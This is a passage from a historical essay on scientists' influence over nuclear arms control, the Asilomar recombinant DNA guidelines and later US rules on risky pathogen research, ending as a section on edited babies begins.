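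Scientific advice had become the text of a government proposal in about two months, but scientists lost control of it just as quickly. Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to represent the United States on the UN commission and gave him the power to make policy, largely because Congress and conservative opinion trusted him. Oppenheimer was in no position to object, because he had made such a bad impression on Truman the previous October that the president called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him at a distance. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the scientists were unhappy about the appointment but were caught unprepared and had no effective response.

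Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. His version removed the great powers' veto on atomic matters and promised "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. It returned mining and refining to private companies. It began with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the United States had revealed anything comparable. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards and the Americans would then decide whether to keep playing.

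Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946, opening with the line "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each state would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. In December the commission voted for Baruch's plan by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and everyone understood the abstentions as a refusal.

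It is tempting to blame Baruch. His changes made a Soviet refusal easier, and some historians suspect that he meant the plan as propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude, however, that clearer and better informed policymaking would probably not have saved international control. They give several reasons:

- After August 1945 Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country.
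- Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them so much of the Soviet Union that its leaders would have seen it as a threat to its survival.
- Any schedule of stages favoured one side, since only one of them had bombs to give up.
- Support in Washington was thin. Many officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe and expected to keep their monopoly for years.

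Only unlikely circumstances might have changed the result, such as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945 or the two powers being equal in both nuclear and conventional arms.

The evidence about Stalin matters most, because opposition from him would have defeated Oppenheimer's version as well as Baruch's. It is also the least complete, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians have done relatively little work on the Soviet side. It is less certain that the American position was fixed. Scientists had told officials since 1944 that the Soviet Union would have a bomb within a few years, while Groves described Soviet industry as an oxcart next to America's automobile. The Soviet test came in August 1949. Officials who had believed the scientists might have wanted an agreement more and offered better terms, though Stalin would still have had to accept them.

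The controls that followed were much more modest. The UN commission dissolved in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 with what *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls "partial measures". The agency inspects civilian plants but does not own them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, came into force in 1970. It suited both superpowers, since each wanted fewer nuclear-armed states and neither had to disarm by a fixed date.

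### What the scientists paid

Lobbying soon made members of the Federation targets. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the FBI and the House Committee on Un-American Activities, which hunted for communists, smeared several of them with selective leaks. Officials often refused to show the scientists' lawyers the relevant papers, saying they were secret. Some of these scientists had campaigned for the 1946 Act, which set up the classification system that officials were now using against them.

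Zaidi and Dafoe give other cases of government pressure on scientists. In March 1948 the House committee denounced Edward Condon, a physicist who directed the National Bureau of Standards, as "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". The Justice Department considered using a law against unauthorised dealings with foreign governments to prosecute Szilard for publishing an open letter to Stalin. The FBI opened an investigation of Einstein in 1950 and collected more than 1,500 pages. As early as 1946, rumours that the committee was going to investigate scientists at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, made some scientists less willing to support international control.

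Oppenheimer's case shows that a senior post gave a scientist little protection. From 1947 he chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main panel of scientific advisers. In October 1949, after the first Soviet test, the panel advised against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that uses nuclear fusion. Three months later Truman ordered the work to go ahead. In December 1953 the government suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, and a three-man board questioned him and his colleagues for almost four weeks the following spring. The board found him loyal but called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing, and voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed by four to one in June 1954, and he never advised the government on nuclear weapons again.

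The hearing punished Oppenheimer partly for advice he had given in confidence, at the government's request. Other advisers almost certainly noticed, but no one can count how many kept quiet as a result. The hearing did not drive all physicists out of government. Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi, who had both testified for Oppenheimer, were on Eisenhower's science committee three years later.

### Fallout and the test ban

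Six weeks before the hearing opened, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had overlooked part of the reaction, and it exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, about twice what they had predicted. According to Waldman, radioactive ash fell for hours on the 23 crew members of the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat outside the danger zone that American physicists had calculated. The men were hauling in their nets as the ash fell, and one of them tasted it. Within days their skin blistered and their hair began to fall out.

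Experts gave reassurances as well as warnings, and the reassuring ones held the official posts. American doctors said that the crew would recover within about a month. Japanese doctors disputed this, and one of the crew, Kuboyama Aikichi, died in September. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, cited his scientific advisers when he told reporters that radiation levels would fall quickly. By then the United States had made the danger zone eight times larger. Tests of the ash found strontium-90, a long-lived substance that raises the risk of leukaemia.

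Bravo was a clear focusing event, and it came before most of the scientists' campaign against testing. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Glaser (2025) notes in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* that the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov first warned that same year about the long-term effects of carbon-14 from the explosions. Sakharov argued that a tiny added risk, spread over the whole population for thousands of years, would cause a great many deaths. But scientists disagreed about both the science and the policy. Edward Teller, the best-known advocate of the hydrogen bomb, answered that the doses were too small to worry about and that testing was necessary.

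The campaign helped to change the agenda for arms talks. Eisenhower had no particular wish to stop testing and preferred other ideas, such as sharing nuclear technology for peaceful uses, but protest at home and abroad persuaded his administration that talks would have to begin with testing. Pauling's influence is hard to separate from that of the fishermen, the Japanese public and the governments of Asia, which had been calling for a halt since 1954. Because of the campaign, a Senate subcommittee summoned him in 1960 and demanded the names of the people who had collected the signatures, which he refused to give.

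Scientists had a more distinctive role in assessing whether countries could cheat on a test ban. In July and August 1958, experts from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could detect a secret nuclear test. They concluded that a network of about 170 land stations, with some ships and on-site inspections, could detect all but the smallest explosions. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing and negotiate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing that autumn, and none resumed until the Soviet Union did in 1961. Technical advice has seldom led so directly to a diplomatic offer, though the American and Soviet governments had convened the experts because they were already considering talks.

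Data from American underground explosions then suggested that telling a small test from an earthquake was harder than the Geneva experts had thought. The Americans asked for more inspections, which the Soviet Union regarded as spying. The two sides eventually came within a few inspections a year of each other, but they never agreed on a number. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, cites an observer of East-West talks in this period who found that Western delegates expected to persuade the other side by logical argument, while their counterparts had instructions from Moscow.

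A ban only on tests in the air, in space or under water was a simpler option because each side could detect such explosions from outside the other's territory, without inspectors. Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a partial ban in August 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, rejected both. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Khrushchev accepted a partial ban the following July, and the three governments signed the treaty on 5 August 1963.

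No discovery about fallout between August 1962 and July 1963 would explain the change in Moscow's position. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China had given him another reason to improve relations with the West. But the crisis can't explain why the treaty banned tests in the atmosphere instead of, say, limiting the number of missiles. Nine years of argument about fallout, and the physicists' work on detection, had left a short list of things that the two sides could ban and check.

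The treaty greatly reduced fallout, making it one of the few nuclear agreements with a measurable benefit. It did not slow the arms race. Testing moved underground, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. A treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996. The Princeton physicist Zia Mian notes that the US Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 in 1999 and that it has never come into force.

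### The treaty on missile defence

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is the main evidence for scientists' slow influence from inside government, because it restricted missile defences, an idea that most people find backwards. The reasoning assumes that each side refrains from attacking because the other could still destroy it in reply. If one side builds a defence good enough to stop a reply weakened by its own first strike, it might survive a war that it started. The other side, fearing this, will build more missiles to get through the defence, and may be tempted to fire first in a crisis. Both are then worse off than if neither had defended its cities. Strategists called the condition they wanted to preserve "strategic stability".

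Adler attributes the treaty's central idea to an American epistemic community of physicists, economists and other analysts. Many of the physicists had worked in the wartime laboratories and then in military summer studies, such as one on air defence at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The economists, many of them connected with the RAND Corporation, an air force-funded research institute, contributed game theory. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at MIT, was staff director of a 1957 government study on how to protect Americans in a nuclear war. He concluded that no defence could work as long as the Soviet Union tried to keep up. Officers found the new theories odd because they seemed to imply that the United States should leave some Soviet forces alone and its own cities exposed.

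Late in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Eisenhower set up a committee of scientists in the White House. Its 18 members included Wiesner, Bethe and Rabi, and Wiesner later became Kennedy's science adviser. In Adler's account, American experts first developed the ideas about arms control. The American government then chose them as its basis for negotiation, Soviet officials came to share them, and the two governments wrote them into the treaty.

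The meetings with Soviet scientists belong to the third stage. The best known were the Pugwash conferences, named after the village in Nova Scotia where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in July 1957. At the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, two Americans, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race. A smaller Soviet-American study group discussed the same argument during the 1960s. It had not reached the Soviet leadership by June 1967, when Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, put it to Premier Alexei Kosygin at a summit. Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack was not. Yet when formal talks began in November 1969, the Soviet delegation was ready to discuss limits on missile defences.

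The meetings are a plausible cause of the change in Soviet views over those two years. The Soviet participants were senior members of their Academy of Sciences who could report to their government. But the United States had also decided to build its own missile defence, and Soviet leaders had good reason to fear American technology. President Nixon valued his version of the system, Safeguard, partly as something to trade away. A Soviet official who had never heard of strategic stability could have favoured a limit to restrain the American system. The treaty might also have been agreed without the meetings, since the Americans could have pressed for limits themselves once the talks had begun.

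American politics also favoured limits on missile defence. Physicists, including Bethe, criticised it publicly from 1968, and residents near the planned sites objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors nearby. In August 1969 Nixon's Safeguard missile defence system survived in the Senate only on the vice-president's casting vote. Nixon could not count on Congress to pay for a large system, so he gave up less than it appeared when he signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972. Scientists may have affected the outcome by making it harder for their own government to refuse such limits.

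*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, and that supporters of the ABM Treaty combined disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival. If that is right, the experts' theory won because it was compatible with what other people wanted for other reasons. Adler's community was itself a coalition of factions united against common opponents, a looser bond than the shared beliefs that Haas requires.

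The influence may also have run the other way. In Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), a historian disputes the standard picture of the arms controllers as independent thinkers whose ideas followed from the logic of strategy, and says the public never knew about many of the arrangements described in the historian's new book. Advisers who depend on the defence establishment may develop theories that suit it. Strategic stability, after all, let both sides keep thousands of weapons and go on improving them. By Mian's figures, the world had about 40,000 nuclear weapons in the late 1960s and about 70,300 in 1986, fourteen years after the treaty.

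### Posts or interests?

The 1946 law fits neither explanation well. Scientists with no official position helped to change it within ten months, against the advice of the best-connected scientists in Washington, and no foreign state had to agree. They needed only a Congress that was open to lobbying and still undecided on the question.

Holding a post was not enough when a scientist's advice conflicted with what leaders believed they needed. Oppenheimer wrote the American plan for international control and later led the panel that opposed the hydrogen bomb, but neither effort succeeded. Wiesner and his colleagues did better, partly because they advised presidents who were already looking for a way to limit the arms race. Eisenhower had said of nuclear war that there were not enough bulldozers to clear the bodies from the streets. The ABM Treaty came fifteen years after Eisenhower created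 his science committee, which supports the claim that influence from inside government is slow, but a single treaty is weak evidence.

Converging state interests better explain when the treaties were signed. The clearest example is the 1963 test ban, which Khrushchev had twice refused before he signed it. This explanation is circular, however, if the only evidence that two states' interests had converged is that they signed. The Cuban crisis and the split with China provide separate evidence for 1963, but there is much less for the Soviet side in 1972.

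Adler's deeper objection is that interests are partly beliefs. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders could not learn from experience whether a missile defence would make them safer and had to rely on somebody's theory. A government's interests changed if it came to see its own defences as dangerous, even though its geography and its enemy had not changed. This argument is persuasive for the American government, where the people and papers are well known. Whether it also holds for the Soviet leaders depends on what their scientists told them between 1967 and 1969, and on whether they listened.

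Beliefs can change back, and the United States announced in December 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty, which it did despite many physicists' objections. Szilard, an early opponent of missile defences who never held a government post, had come to doubt the power of argument decades earlier. In 1962 he helped found the Council for a Livable World, a lobby that raises money for election campaigns. He had concluded, in words that Mian quotes, that "the sweet voice of reason alone could not do the job", but he thought it might if combined with substantial campaign contributions.

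## Did the Asilomar meeting decide how genetic engineering was regulated?

In February 1975, molecular biologists who worried about genetic engineering met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They mostly had to persuade one another, whereas physicists who wanted to restrain nuclear weapons had to persuade governments to give something up. Organisers of later meetings on biology and AI have borrowed Asilomar's format or name.

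Researchers make recombinant DNA by cutting a piece of DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another, possibly of an unrelated species. They can then put the combined DNA into a bacterium, which copies the foreign piece every time it divides.

### From one experiment to a moratorium

The first warning concerned an experiment planned by Janet Mertz, a doctoral student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford University. In June 1971 she told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Robert Pollack, who taught the course, contacted Berg and insisted that the experiment stop, because bacteria carrying a cancer gene might spread through the population. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he suspended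 the work that winter. In January 1973 he and others held an earlier meeting at Asilomar on the hazards of tumour viruses. Some of those present thought caution could also do harm. Francis Black of Yale's medical school argued that even if five or ten people died, "this might be a small price" for the lives that cancer research would save (Yi, 2025).

More scientists began to worry once the technique became easy. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told a specialist meeting, a Gordon Research Conference, that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined DNA from two sources and grown it in bacteria. The audience voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, and the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, published the letter. In it they warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked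 the Academy to study the problem.

The Academy gave the job to a committee led by Berg, whose members included Baltimore. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, the committee asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The committee admitted that it was relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, to consider setting up an advisory committee, and it called for an international meeting early the next year.

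Many scientists protested the moratorium, but they complied with it. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says that everyone observed it. By contrast, the physicists of 1940 had withheld their papers but continued their experiments.

However, the moratorium required little of scientists, since it lasted seven months and covered a short list of experiments in a small field. Berg's committee kept the list short partly so that other scientists would accept it, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a second case study for MIRI.

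### The meeting

About 150 scientists from 15 countries came to Asilomar, along with lawyers, officials and journalists. They had three and a half days to decide whether the pause should end and what should replace it. David Baltimore, a virologist and one of the organisers, opened the meeting by excluding the genetic engineering of humans and military uses of the technique from discussion.

The organisers did not expect agreement. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their universities if the research injured somebody. Grace reports that his talk frightened the audience and encouraged them to agree on recommendations the next day. The organisers had hoped to issue the report as their own without a vote, but participants insisted on voting, and an overwhelming majority supported the recommendations. The opponents included Cohen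 and also James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the moratorium.

The organisers' report, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, concluded that most of the research should go ahead with safeguards, which should be strict at first and change as scientists learned more. It deferred only experiments that used toxin genes, cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products, or DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Aidinoff and Kaiser write in Issues in Science and Technology that the meeting recommended extending the moratorium, but that is true only of these experiments.

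### How the rules matched containment to risk

Participants at Asilomar adopted the principle that the more dangerous an experiment might be, the harder it should be for the organism to escape and survive. NIH turned this principle into detailed guidelines with four levels of physical containment, as Talbot describes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

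| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air that flows inwards throughout the laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves, with further barriers around them |

The new idea at Asilomar was biological containment, which meant using bacteria that could hardly live outside a laboratory. Most researchers already used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Geneticists could weaken it further, for example by making it dependent on a nutrient that is scarce in nature, or sensitive to sunlight and bile. The guidelines set three levels of biological containment, and researchers using the upper two had to send NIH data on how well the bacteria survived.

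If the two kinds of barrier fail independently, their effects multiply. For example, if one bacterium in 1,000 gets out of the laboratory and one escaped bacterium in a million survives, only one in a billion gets past both barriers.

At Asilomar the scientists matched precautions to estimated risk, as in their recommendations for animal DNA. They reasoned that mammalian DNA might contain hidden viruses able to infect people, and that frog DNA was less likely to. They therefore recommended that anyone putting random pieces of mammalian DNA into bacteria use weakened bacteria in a moderately secure laboratory, the third of their four safety levels. For frog DNA the second level was enough, with the safest bacteria then available. Researchers could relax the precautions for a piece of mammalian DNA once they knew what it contained. The scientists had very little data for any of these rankings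 and admitted that estimating the risks would be "difficult and intuitive at first".

The scientists' advice directly shaped the rules. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) dates NIH's advisory committee to October 1974, so the committee came from Berg's letter and predated the Asilomar meeting. It first met the day after Asilomar ended and proposed guidelines in December 1975. In February 1976, NIH director Donald Fredrickson held a hearing to which he invited both scientists and members of the public. Some witnesses thought the research was spreading before anyone understood its risks, some objected that private laboratories would be exempt, and others wanted the public to have a larger say. On 23 June, Fredrickson announced guidelines that largely followed the scientists' proposal.

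### Who else made the rules

The guidelines applied only to NIH-funded research, although other federal agencies soon adopted them for their own grants. They did not bind companies or settle whether a town had to accept the research.

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up that second question on the evening that Fredrickson announced the guidelines, when Mayor Alfred Vellucci held a public hearing on the work at Harvard and MIT. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake", he said. The city council called for a six-month halt to experiments at the P3 and P4 levels and appointed a review board. Its members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 they recommended allowing the research, and the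 council passed an ordinance the next month.

The Cambridge ordinance went further than the federal rules. Aidinoff and Kaiser report that residents called for a city biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. They add that citizens in Ann Arbor, Madison, San Diego and other cities examined the guidelines closely before settling on local rules. Talbot, who was an NIH official, describes the Cambridge ordinance more modestly, as the NIH guidelines with a few added restrictions. He lists five other towns, as well as New York State and Maryland, that made the guidelines compulsory.

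The Cambridge board could have recommended a ban, but after months of hearings it accepted most of what the scientists had written. The scientists' text had no legal force until elected bodies adopted it.

Congress came close to doing the same for the whole country. Members introduced 16 bills in 1977, and more than 100 witnesses testified. Johnson records that some bills would have stopped all the research until someone had assessed the risk, while others would have licensed researchers and laboratories. One bill in each chamber got through full committee, but neither reached the floor. A weaker bill in 1980, which would only have required companies and other exempt laboratories to notify the government of their work, also failed.

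The bills may have failed for several reasons. Members disagreed about the provisions. Cohen and other scientists opposed legislation. In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Berg later told Grace that people lost interest in a ban because of the prospect of commercial products. If he was right, the scientists avoided legislation partly because of an industry that they had not discussed at Asilomar.

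NIH then loosened the guidelines. A revision in December 1978 lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted some entirely. In 1981 NIH exempted most work with K-12, the strain that about 80 per cent of studies used. Baltimore and another biologist proposed in April 1981 to make the guidelines voluntary, but the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 to keep them compulsory for institutions that took NIH money.

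The committee began with 14 scientists, and at their suggestion it added a professor of government and a bioethicist in 1976. The 1978 revision enlarged it to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each university's safety committee also had to include two people from outside the university to represent the local community.

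Britain brought in non-scientists sooner. The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which the government set up in 1976, included trade unionists and representatives of the public interest from the start. A government working party on genetic manipulation had already reported to Parliament in January 1975, six months after Berg's letter and a month before Asilomar. This timing suggests that British officials would have written rules even without the meeting. It is much weaker evidence that they would have acted without the scientists' warning, because Berg's letter had appeared in the British journal *Nature*. The two countries were also not independent of each other, since Sydney Brenner, one of Asilomar's organisers, worked in England.

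### The patent and the race for insulin

In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter asking for the moratorium. Most people at Asilomar did not know about the application, and historians have recently paid more attention to it.

Yi reconstructs the affair from Stanford's files and the scientists' papers. Niels Reimers, who ran the university's licensing office, read in the *New York Times* that bacteria might one day make insulin, and he persuaded a hesitant Cohen to apply for a patent. Reimers told NIH that Stanford would use the patent to prevent misuse of the technique, but conceded that the main safeguard was the responsible conduct of scientists. In January 1975 John Morrow, a student of Berg's who had done a crucial experiment with Cohen and Boyer, wrote to Berg and the two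 inventors to ask why the application left him out. Berg, who was preparing for Asilomar, feared publicity about the patent would derail the discussion of safety. Another co-author, Robert Helling, asked Cohen about the application at the meeting, but Cohen refused to discuss it.

The patent application did not break the moratorium, which applied only to experiments. Stanford's lawyers said that neither inventor would profit from it personally. But participants at the meeting judged the technique's risks without knowing that a university had applied to patent it. Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out.

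Some scientists also lost more than others by holding back. Mertz had worked out an easy way to join DNA by 1972, and she might have been the first to clone a gene if she had not given up the project because of its hazards. Yi argues that suspending work on tumour viruses gave Cohen and Boyer, who used other material, the chance to take the lead.

Commercial competition tested the guidelines in 1977, when several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene. A researcher at UCSF used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. Members of the laboratory discovered the breach in February but kept working with the resulting bacteria for several weeks before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

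The companies behaved better than many people had feared. Grace found that they followed the guidelines voluntarily, and often more rigorously than universities did, because they could afford the equipment and had strong reasons to comply. The guidelines also led Genentech to redesign its main project, building an insulin gene from chemicals. The guidelines mainly addressed unknown fragments of natural DNA, so a synthetic gene did not require a P4 laboratory, the strictest level of containment. Arthur Riggs, a chemist on the project, recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan".

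### What people have concluded from Asilomar

Berg thought the meeting showed that scientists could govern themselves and earn trust by doing so. He told Grace that scientists won public confidence by raising the danger themselves, pausing their work and accepting strict rules, and that they would have lost it if outsiders had raised the danger first. He thought inviting journalists helped, because nobody could then call the meeting secret. He and Baltimore also believed the meeting succeeded because they restricted it to scientific questions.

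Critics have objected most to that restriction. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky and the historian Susan Wright, who both wrote early histories of the controversy, and later scholars such as Benjamin Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, argue that the organisers reduced a large public question to one of laboratory safety. This left out weapons, the ethics of altering people, and commerce. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but did not. Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, complained that the meeting assessed "experiments that scientists were particularly interested in doing". An essay for the fiftieth anniversary, which the Center for Genetics and Society excerpts, argues that holding up Asilomar as a model has given scientists autonomy in the short run but led the public to distrust them in the long run.

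The critics are right about the agenda, but some omissions mattered more than others. Leaving out weapons probably changed little. When NIH's committee considered a ban on using the technique for biological weapons in June 1982, it decided that the 1972 convention already covered them, and a condition on American research grants would have added little to a treaty. Leaving out commerce mattered more, because guidelines written for grant-holders did not bind companies, and that gap led to the fight in Congress. Berg and Baltimore still have a reasonable defence, since the scientists barely agreed on laboratory safety in three and a half days and would hardly have settled the ethics of altering human beings as well.

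Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that the biologists' self-policing was "a small part of a much larger process", and that responsible rules came from long negotiation with people outside science. They also credit the Cambridge ordinance with building the trust that let the city become a centre of biotechnology, though this is hard to test because Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway. They are right that the process needed more than scientists' authority, since scientists alone could not have made the rules binding in Cambridge or decided that Congress would leave the matter to NIH. Their argument is less convincing about what the rules said, because local boards mostly started from the scientists' text and kept most of it.

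### How far the influence reached

The biologists got officials' attention and a place in the talks almost at once, because NIH asked them to write the rules. Their influence on the text is very well documented. The rules set out four levels of laboratory containment and three levels of weakened bacteria, a scheme that officials would have been unlikely to invent without knowing about Asilomar.

We can only guess what would have happened if Berg's committee had kept quiet. NIH already worried about infections from tumour viruses, so it might have issued some rules of its own. Journalists and activists might have discovered the issue a few years later, once companies were involved, and Congress might then have passed a stricter law. But the scientists' alarm helped create the demand for legislation in 1977, and without it the research might have continued for years under ordinary laboratory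 practice. The warning's most likely effect was to bring rules earlier and in a form that scientists could revise quickly.

Compliance was also high, though conditions were unusually favourable. One agency paid for most of the work and could withdraw the money, the field was small, and the scientists expected Congress to step in if they misbehaved. This was the situation described earlier, in which society knows little about a danger but can easily control the research.

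Evidence that the rules prevented harm is much weaker, because the main danger was probably very small. In 1983, Talbot wrote that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. The safety record from the early years is weak evidence that the danger was small, since precautions were strictest then. The record after NIH relaxed the rules is stronger evidence, because researchers did far more experiments with far less containment and still caused no known outbreak.

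The warning could still have been reasonable, since a small chance of an epidemic can justify a seven-month pause. Grace found no strong argument for safety that scientists in 1975 should have seen, but she also found no strong evidence that they had been close to disaster. The scientists also had reason to distrust their own judgment. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that colleagues tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were dangerous.

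Grace also concludes that the precautions would have helped against a real danger, but by an unknown amount. The weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed. In her hypothetical example, organisms escape about once a month and safety rules halve the chance of an outbreak. The rules would prevent half the illness if the organisms caused stomach aches, but would delay the disaster by about a month if a single escape would destroy civilisation. She also doubts that the participants would have stopped most of their research on a moderate suspicion of danger, because many of them strongly wanted to continue it and to keep regulators out.

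Asilomar probably prevented some ordinary laboratory infections, though nobody seems to have counted how many. Scientists from other fields had been rushing into the work with no training in handling microbes, and some still sucked liquids into glass tubes by mouth. When Berg had his own staff tested for antibodies to SV40 after the 1973 meeting, all of them had been exposed to it, although none had fallen ill. Berg later counted better laboratory safety among the most important results of Asilomar.

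## Have later pauses and summits in biology had the same effect?

Biologists have tried to repeat Asilomar at least three times this century. In 2012 influenza researchers paused some of their experiments. In 2015 geneticists asked one another not to make babies from edited embryos, and in December 2024 a group of scientists asked everyone not to create mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each time, at least one government eventually adopted a binding rule. The strictest rules on influenza research came only after a pandemic, and the strictest rules on edited babies came only after a scandal.

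### Fourteen years of rules on influenza

In 2011, research teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin announced that they had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. The American government asked an advisory board of scientists whether journals should print the results. The board first recommended removing some details. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), this compromise proved unworkable, and the board had to choose between publishing everything and nothing. In March 2012 it chose to publish everything.

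In January 2012, about 40 leading influenza researchers agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days so that governments could consider it. They later extended the pause to a year. Like Berg's committee in 1974, they wanted both colleagues and officials to act, but they stopped after the contested experiments were over and defended the research in the letter announcing the pause.

Officials responded quickly. In March 2012 the government told its agencies to review the riskiest pathogen research they were funding. It released two more policy documents in February 2013, a month after the pause ended, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*. These policies called for reviews but did not ban any research.

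In October 2014 the government went further and stopped funding experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and other scientists had called for a halt in July. But there had also been accidents at government laboratories that summer, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax. Both the scientists and the White House cited the accidents, so the accidents were probably the more immediate cause of the halt. The first Trump administration lifted it in 2017 and introduced a procedure for reviewing risky proposals, according to Zimmer and Anthes (2025) of the New York Times.

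The next changes followed Covid. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from animals or a laboratory. New rules in May 2024 required more studies to undergo special review. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the rules to the pandemic and to worries about American-funded work in Wuhan. A year later, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding the most dangerous experiments. Reason (2025) reported that NIH stopped considering new grants for such work two days later and announced in June that it would suspend existing ones.

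In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) permanently banned federal funding for research that would make a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. An independent board must review proposals that might come close to the prohibited research. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The ban does not cover privately funded research, and officials say extending it would require further legislation. Agencies planned to start applying the policy in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

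Scientists had supplied much of the ban's wording long before. Its seven items repeat, almost word for word, a list in the March 2012 policy, where they were grounds for review. Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of them date from a 2004 report by a committee of American scientists. Scientific advice therefore influenced the text of the ban, but the ban came more than 14 years after the dispute over the two papers, and Covid and the 2024 election better explain why a list for reviewers became a list of prohibitions.

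Many scientists who had wanted tighter control were uneasy about the result. Lipsitch thought officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted from Science in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology argued that the ban would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects stopped in 2025 remain suspended and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

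Disagreement among the experts probably contributed to this outcome. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that before the 2024 rules, some researchers wanted an independent agency to decide on risky experiments, while others feared that new restrictions would stifle useful work without making anyone safer. Politics largely settled the issue, as Haas would have expected.

### Edited babies

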